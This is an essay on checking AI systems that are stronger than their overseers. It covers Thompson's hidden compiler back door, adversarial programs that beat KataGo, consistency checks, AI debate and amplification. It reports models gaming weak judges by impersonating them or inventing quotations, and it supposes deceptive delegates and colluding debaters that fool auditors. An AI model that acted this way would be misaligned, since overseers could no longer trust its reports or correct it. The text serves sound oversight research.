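Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into binary code, which a computer can run and people can hardly read at all. Compilers are programs too, and the compiler for a language is often written in that same language. Someone who wants a new version of the compiler feeds its source code to the old version. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how this allows an attacker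 to hide a back door where nobody reading source code will find it:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when the compiler translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens every account. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will see the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second change. When the compiler recognises that it is translating *a compiler*, it inserts both changes into the result.
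3. The attacker translates this source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

Every source file is now clean, but whenever someone rebuilds the compiler, they use the subverted binary, which puts both changes back. A reviewer could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they did not write themselves. As in the regress of auditors, the login program was safe only if the compiler was safe, the compiler only if the previous compiler was, and so on back to the first.

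### Wheeler's second compiler

David A. Wheeler described a defence in 2005 and worked it out fully in his doctoral dissertation of 2009. He called it diverse double-compiling. Suppose people have a compiler binary, A, and the source code, S, that it should have come from. They suspect that A contains something that S does not. They get hold of a second compiler, T, that somebody else wrote, and proceed in three steps:

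1. They translate S with T. The result is a new compiler, X. Its binary looks nothing like A, because T has its own way of translating, but X *does* what S describes.
2. They translate S again, this time with X. The result is another compiler, Y.
3. They compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, both A and Y are the result of translating S with a compiler that does what S describes. Two compilers that do the same job must give the same output for the same input, so A and Y are identical bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's additions, Y lacks them, and the files differ.

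The comparison takes no intelligence, and T can be slow and produce slow programs, as long as it translates S correctly. X will then be slow too, but it will still produce the same Y. People can therefore use a compiler small enough for a few of them to inspect to audit a large industrial one that nobody could inspect. Some compilers insert the date or make arbitrary choices that vary from run to run, so a mismatch does not always mean an attack, and people have to remove such differences first. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S for back doors.

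The test depends on T not sharing A's subversion. T may have many ordinary errors, and even back doors of its own, provided that they do not affect how it translates S. The test would fail if T recognised S and inserted the same additions that A contains. As in the earlier example with two AI systems, what matters is how likely T is to be subverted *given that A is*. That chance may be tiny for two compilers written decades apart by rival companies, but it is much greater if one was built with the help of the other. People can also repeat the test with a third and a fourth compiler, and an attacker would need to have subverted all of them to avoid detection.

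Lean's developers now use a related idea. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A user who runs both relies on two compilers instead of one. De Moura thinks an error in Lean's compiler or its supporting software is very unlikely to exist in Rust's too. His argument is good for accidental errors but weaker against an attacker with access to both compilers.

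A company could test an AI model in the same way by rerunning its training from the same code and data, on other hardware and with other compilers, and comparing the two sets of weights (the numbers that training produces). Getting the weights to match would be difficult because small differences in the order of the calculations change the result. A match would show that nobody had tampered with the model after training, but not whether training itself had made it deceptive, because a faithful rerun would reproduce any deception.

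## Weak opponents that exposed errors in superhuman Go and chess programs

The best Go programs play far better than any human. Nobody can prove that an opening move on a full-sized board is the best one, and a person who disagrees with the program is usually wrong. But people can still look for errors by searching for an opponent that beats it. In 2022 researchers built an opponent that played Go about as well as a beginner but beat one of these programs.

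### How a bad player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search explores the moves that could follow. KataGo plays better when the search visits more positions before each move. Without search it is about as good as a weak professional, and beyond about 128 visits per move it is superhuman.

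These estimates come from Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, who trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo:

1. The adversary started as a small network with random weights.
2. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When it searched ahead, it asked KataGo's network how KataGo was likely to reply. It could submit any position but could not see the network's weights.
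4. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version, and later to the strongest version with more and more search.

The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The patch created a new error, since in some positions every move except a pass loses stones. The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned a different trick.

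This adversarial program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on a fast home computer, the program still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it lost to one of the researchers, a novice at Go. It ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

The adversary built a small group that looked dead and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary closed in on the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, a player with only a few months' experience might have found the move that would have saved the ring.

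KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The network may count a group's liberties by a simple rule that passes information from stone to stone. Such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases but fail on rings, which are so rare in ordinary games that training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

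### Why a second strong program would not have helped

A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Other strong programs had the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat those programs. People also beat Sai and FineArt by using the trick themselves.

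If someone had asked Leela Zero to check KataGo's confidence in a ring position, it would probably have made the same mistake as KataGo. The two programs came from different developers and had separate weights, but both had learned by playing against themselves. As a peer auditor, Leela Zero might have looked excellent on ordinary positions, where both programs are usually right, and still have failed in the positions where KataGo most needed checking.

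Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits and let it search again with 500,000 visits. It found a winning move in eight of them, so a slow copy of KataGo could have caught most of these errors in a fast one. But these games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against relatively little search. In five positions from games that the final adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

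The adversary was weaker than KataGo in general capability, but it had better information about its opponent and trained for about a million games, using 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The frozen KataGo could not adapt, and the rules of Go determined who had won each game. An auditor of a government's reservoir plan would have no such clear result to learn from. Ordinary use is a poor substitute for a deliberate search for errors. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these errors.

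### Attempts to remove the error

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. With this training, KataGo soon lost almost no games to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation of the same attack.

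Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after KataGo had trained for longer, and added two of their own. In one, a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's does. The researchers trained new adversaries against all three defences, and each adversary learned to win by capturing a ring.

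| Program attacked, at 65,536 visits per move | Games won by the new adversary | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo copy after nine rounds against adversaries | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the researchers trained the vision transformer only briefly. It still played at about the level of top humans, so its defeat is good evidence that KataGo's type of network was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that plays only against itself may never be exposed to the weaknesses in its own style.

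The defences made attacks harder. One adversary, trained with 5% of the computing power used to train the nine-round copy, won 81% of games when the copy used 512 visits per move but only 4% when it used 4,096. But none of the defended programs avoided the fatal mistakes as reliably as an amateur, who could do so virtually every time. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones and relied on a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recapturing.

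A program can thus pass an old test because it has learned the test. If an auditor's earlier findings were used to train an AI delegate, a clean result from that auditor is weak evidence. People need an auditor that can look for new faults in the current version.

More recent work has reduced the error but has not shown that it is gone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that combines KataGo's type of network with transformer layers. In games that started from 24 openings already containing a ring, the original adversary beat this network 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a similar network without those layers. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and the earlier defences failed when they were tested that way.

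In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed KataGo's exploitability among the known imperfections of Go programs. The KataGo project released a strong new network in March 2026. Tseng and colleagues attacked only versions up to May 2024, so their results don't show whether the newer network has the error.

### Two answers that cannot both be right

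Adversarial testing requires a game that the adversary can win. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a method that also works when nobody can tell whether a single answer is right. The tester asks questions x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy a relation P, chosen so that the true answers must satisfy a known relation Q. If a system *f* gives answers *f*(x₁), …, *f*(xₙ) that violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the tester does not know which.

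If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change either side's chances. A tester who can't tell who is winning can therefore still find errors by checking whether a program gives the position the same rating before and after. Fluri and colleagues ran this check on 200,000 random positions with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of positions, and by more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a win, in 0.09% (about 180 positions).

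Such positions are rare in real games, but another check found an error that could have decided a game. A program's evaluation of a position should barely change after its recommended move is played. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate fell to zero.

A tester can check a model's forecasts by asking for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. The two probabilities must add up to 100%. Fluri and colleagues tried 175 such pairs of questions on the language models of the time. One pair was whether women would make up more than half of the US Senate in 2035, and whether they would make up half or less. The total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5.

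The method even applies to decisions on which people disagree. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases it refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. People can see that something is wrong with these answers without knowing the right bail policy.

A violation is always a real error if the tester has understood the questions correctly, so the false alarm rate can be close to zero. The detection rate is much harder to know. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared the consistency of several forecasters with their accuracy on questions that had since been resolved. One of the best checks was that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. On questions from forecasting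 sites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error, partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Some other checks gave almost no information about accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by adjusting them to be more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate. As with KataGo, removing the faults that a test detected did little to remove others.

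### Why finding nothing proves little

If a tester draws 300,000 positions at random from ordinary games and finds no error, the tester can be 95% confident that the program errs in fewer than one in 100,000 such positions. This is useful if future positions resemble the sample, but it gives little assurance against an opponent who chooses the positions. Ring positions are so rare in ordinary play that a large random sample might contain hardly any, but the adversary could create one in almost every game.

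Searching for errors deliberately is more informative than testing random positions. Fluri and colleagues used a program that bred chess positions to make Leela's ratings disagree as much as possible, and found up to nine times as many large disagreements as with random positions. But if such a search finds nothing, the tester often cannot tell whether the program is sound or the search was too weak. In the nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, some intermediate versions of KataGo seemed to resist attack, but the researchers think their adversaries had got stuck during training, since the final adversary beat every version.

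A tester can certify that no errors remain only by covering every case, either by checking each one or by proof. This is possible for Connect Four, for which the result of perfect play is known. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked programs trained by self-play against exact answers for Connect Four and another game, and found that they could play strongly without routinely playing perfectly. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check. A solver can sometimes certify a local fight, though not the rest of the game, by producing a solution tree, which gives a winning reply to every move the opponent might try.

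Even if a tester could ask every possible question, consistency checks would not show whether the answers were true, because a coherent picture of the world can obey the laws of probability and still be false. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. A delegate that wants a reservoir built could invent a slightly drier future and answer every question about rainfall, crops and river levels as if it believed in it. Asking separate copies of the delegate would not expose the lie if they all invented the same future, so the tester would need a fact from a source other than the delegate.

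## Debate between equally strong systems before a weaker judge

If separate copies of a delegate might all tell the same false story, people could give each copy a reason to expose the others. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game with this aim in *AI safety via debate*. Two equally strong AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

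Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. A novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays the best reply it can find, and the two copies finish the game, the novice only has to count the score.

### How a dispute narrows to one number

Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are up to 100. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She must split the range in two and give counts for the halves that add up to 26. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice must split that half in the same way.

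| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 for 91 | 91 |

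The judge checks whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but whenever a total is false, the count for at least one of its halves is false too. If she had said 25, Bob would have ended up at a number she was right about, whichever halves he disputed. For the primes up to a billion, the dispute would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number.

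In every round, Bob has to know which half is wrong, which takes about as much skill as Alice needed to count the primes. If he were much weaker, he might challenge the correct half and lose even though Alice was lying. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be evenly matched, which is easy to arrange by running both from the same weights. But debaters with the same weights also have the same blind spots. Two copies of the early KataGo would have misjudged a ring position in the same way, and neither would have warned the judge. Debate is therefore better at exposing a lie that one debater can detect than an error that both make.

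### The complexity result and optimal play

Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through debate, provided that both sides play optimally and make at most polynomially many statements. If a single system gives the judge an answer and its evidence, such a judge can settle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate.

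A single prover can also reach PSPACE if the judge asks random questions about polynomials. But this method only works for questions that someone can turn into algebra, while a debate can end in any judgment a person can make. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to remove this limit by extending one-prover proofs to computations that consult an outside source of judgment. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge of a debate needs to inspect very few bits of the transcript to decide correctly, even for complex tasks.

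The theorem's weak point is its assumption of optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best possible statement, however much computation this takes. In the counting game, Bob would always have to know the true count for each half.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people who played the game dishonestly had learned to exploit this assumption. They made long arguments that both debaters knew were wrong somewhere, but in which neither could find the mistake.

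For example, suppose that Alice and Bob had debated in 1900 whether 2⁶⁷ − 1, the number Cole later factored in his silent lecture, was prime. Édouard Lucas had proved in 1876 that it was not, without finding a factor. Alice claims that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 12 billion. Alice splits the numbers up to 12 billion into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows from Lucas's proof that one of them does, but not which. If he guesses which half in each round, his chance of arriving at the factor, 193,707,721, is about one in 12 billion. Otherwise the judge ends up checking a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

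Computers now factor Cole's number instantly, so Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. They think an honest debater might win this dispute by explaining that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, unlike a factor. But for the physics questions about icebergs, trains and a ball on a string in their experiments, they could not find any sign that identified the dishonest arguments. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest expert would say and that has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong.

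The judge then sees one debater defending a long argument and the other insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the second debater were lying. Checking steps at random helps only if flaws are common, since checking one random step of a 1,000-step argument with a single flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish only what the honest debater could verify with its own computing power.

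This rules out many well-founded judgments that are hard to explain to a layperson. A delegate might be justified in thinking that a valley is safe for a reservoir because it has learned from thousands of other valleys. To defend this judgment in a debate, it would have to build a different argument from smaller steps, and even the delegate might not be able to find the flaws in that argument.

### Writing out every step

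*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits both debaters to polynomial time instead of assuming they have unlimited computing power. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other points to a step, and the human judges only that one. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

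Under this rule, Alice would have to write down the division for each of the 12 billion possible factors, and Bob could repeat the divisions with about the same effort until he found the false one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a human could judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. For example, an AI system asked to change a large program would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

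### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to narrowing the dispute but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
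4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. In the last round, the error is the gap between Bob's estimate and the human's judgment. In earlier rounds, Alice scores when Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his earlier ones.

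Suppose Alice divides the 12 billion possible factors into 12 equal ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, so he gives each subclaim, that a particular range contains no factor, a probability of 11/12. Assume for simplicity that the judge can check a whole range. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 11/12 is too low, she gains 1/12 in 11 cases out of 12 and loses 11/12 in the remaining case. On average she gains (11/12 × 1/12) − (1/12 × 11/12) = 0. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the factor is. Bob can therefore keep giving her main claim a low probability without finding the factor.

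But a dishonest Bob could use the same freedom against an honest Alice. Suppose she has a sound argument that needs all of its 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong, but that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99% probability of being correct and rejects the conclusion. Alice can prove any step, but each proof shows only that his estimate for that step was off by one percentage point.

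To prevent this, the theorem requires the honest argument to be stable. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is fairly small. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is only 4.

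If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can win by telling the truth. If her argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim. If she lies, she loses on average, whether or not her argument is stable. Instability therefore raises an auditor's false alarm rate instead of letting deception through, which is the safer way to fail. Mathematical proofs are a bad fit for the protocol because one wrong step can ruin them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the mathematical parts of an argument to Lean.

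The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a delegate could still lie successfully about one rare and important decision. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the procedure that constructs it uses the true answers, which nobody has. Training may or may not find such an estimator. The training signal also becomes rarer with each added round. If ρ is 4 and the debate has ten rounds, it might take around a million debates to get one useful training signal. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error before joining as co-authors.

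### Experiments with weaker judges

None of these theorems shows that a real judge will decide well, so researchers have tried debate with people and language models. Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues' judge was a small program that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

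In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, before judges who could not read the story. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and people were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, where a single AI system argues for one answer that is wrong half the time, stronger consultants made the judges less accurate.

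These debaters could quote from the story, and a quotation is a kind of certificate. But a superintelligence's main advantage might be better reasoning about facts that everyone can see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks that test such reasoning, in mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat judges answering on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

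Later experiments help explain why. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem and another copy of it criticise the solution before a weaker judge. They compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. The score in the last column, from 0 to 100, averages how well the judge recognises right solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones.

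| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |

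The capability gap alone does not explain the results. Of the third and fourth pairs, the third has the smaller gap, yet only its judge benefited. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a clear benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism worked as well as a debate with rebuttals.

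Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

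Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 91%. None of the three small open models improved, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models and non-expert humans were both far less capable than the debaters, but of these two groups only the humans improved, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to whether debate will help unless we also know what kind of judge is involved.

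Very weak judges may do better when the advisers collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this protocol than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. But the protocol removes the opposed incentives of debate, which would be a serious loss if the advisers were deceptive.

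### Training against a judge that can be fooled

A judge that is reliable at first may become unreliable when a system trains for a long time to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not learn during the experiment and was not given the correct answers.

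Without an opponent, the stronger model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which won by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when it trained with the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy no longer fell after the peak.

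Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The weaker judge lost reliability faster, and the critic began inventing quotations. When the first debater could reply to the critic, accuracy nearly returned to the level reached with the normal judge. An extra round can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, although the replies also included accusations and words in capital letters.

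The critic is rewarded for winning, whether or not it is right. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this, but also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

### Confirmation bias

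People are prone to confirmation bias, favouring information that fits what they already believe. This is a problem when they have to check a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model that they knew was correct most of the time. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right in 75% of cases. After talking to it, the participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

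Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a very short debate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to show an overall benefit. But they did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong, which are the ones an audit is meant to catch. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

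In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people working alone (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. The participants may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things that the AI system does not.

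Ideally, the judge in a debate would not know which side the delegate favours, but style can sway the verdict even then. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include tricks such as jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, which accused an innocent suspect as often as the culprit. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. A debater trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way.

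Truth may not have much of an advantage without an opponent to challenge falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths if people were unsure of the answer. These conversations had no opponent, so the result does not refute the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But it does mean that the judge depends heavily on the opponent to expose falsehoods.

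### Whether the debaters will oppose each other

Debate rewards a peer auditor for every fault it exposes, which is meant to make it less likely to cover for a deceptive delegate. People must trust that each system will expose the other's faults and that the judge can settle the last step, but they don't need to trust either system by itself. If both conditions hold, the regress ends with the judge, because the remaining question is small enough that no further auditor is needed.

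One objection is that the debaters may cooperate. Two copies of a deceptive system might care more about keeping a shared secret than about winning. Irving and colleagues reply that a debater who lets a lie pass loses the game, and that repeated play doesn't change this because the game is still zero-sum. They advise against rewarding both debaters for being honest, since the game would then no longer be zero-sum. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so the two could earn the reward by telling consistent lies.

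This argument is convincing if the debaters care only about the reward. But they might also want something outside the game, such as for both copies to stay in use. Irving and colleagues consider the extreme case of a debater that hacks the game's code so that both sides win forever. They answer that its opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but admit that this leaves them uneasy. The opponent would have to refuse to cooperate just when cooperating would benefit it most.

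Kenton and colleagues came close to testing this. With the weakened judge, they told the first debater to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic was therefore supposed to defend any wrong answer, so the two had in effect been told to cooperate. Training overrode the first debater's instructions, and its accuracy peaked about as high as with normal instructions. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge was less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call such instructions a mild test. A goal that a model acquired during its own training could be much harder to remove than a sentence in its prompt.

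Irving and colleagues mainly want to use debate to train honest systems, which would then answer questions without an opponent. To use debate as an audit, people have to hold debates about the delegate's real decisions and give the critic a reason to keep looking for faults in them. They could keep training the critic on a random sample of these debates, so that staying silent would always risk a lower reward. The reward would still depend on the judge's verdict, because nobody has a known correct answer to check a real decision against.

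## Chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one

In a debate, the same judge has to decide between more and more capable debaters as AI improves. People could instead replace the auditor whenever they replace the delegate. They would begin with an AI system about as capable as human experts and check it themselves. That system would then check a slightly more capable one, which would check the next, and so on up to superintelligence. No auditor would face a delegate far more capable than itself. People would trust the system at the top because the system just below had checked it, and so on down to the first system, which they had checked themselves.

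### Where the idea comes from

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a cautious way to make a group of digital minds more intelligent. A few members receive an enhancement first, and a panel of members without it studies whether it has corrupted their motives. The rest receive it only if the panel is satisfied. Bostrom also imagined a hierarchy in which each layer of minds watches a somewhat more intelligent layer, with a small number of people in overall control. If each layer is half the size of the one it watches, all the watchers together are no larger than the most intelligent layer, which does the work, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. To make up for their lower intelligence, the watchers can record everything the watched minds do, test them in simulated situations and restore them to an earlier state.

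Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way for each version of a system to help train the next. They called it iterated amplification:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
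4. Developers train the model to give this answer directly, without the person or the copies.
5. The improved model helps the person with still harder questions.

For example, the question might be where a card ends up after 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. The person asks the model where the card is after 32 shuffles and gets position 9. The person then asks where a card that starts at position 9 is after another 32 shuffles and gets position 40. Together, the two answers give a training example for 64 shuffles, even though the model could handle only 32.

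The overseer in this scheme, a person working with several copies of the model, is slightly *more* capable than the single model it trains. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks, including one like the card example. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. But a short program written to split the questions stood in for the person, so the experiments don't show whether people could split up a question of economic policy. Mistakes can also build up. If a model is wrong about one shuffle in 100 and nothing corrects this, its answers for 64 shuffles will be right only about 53% of the time.

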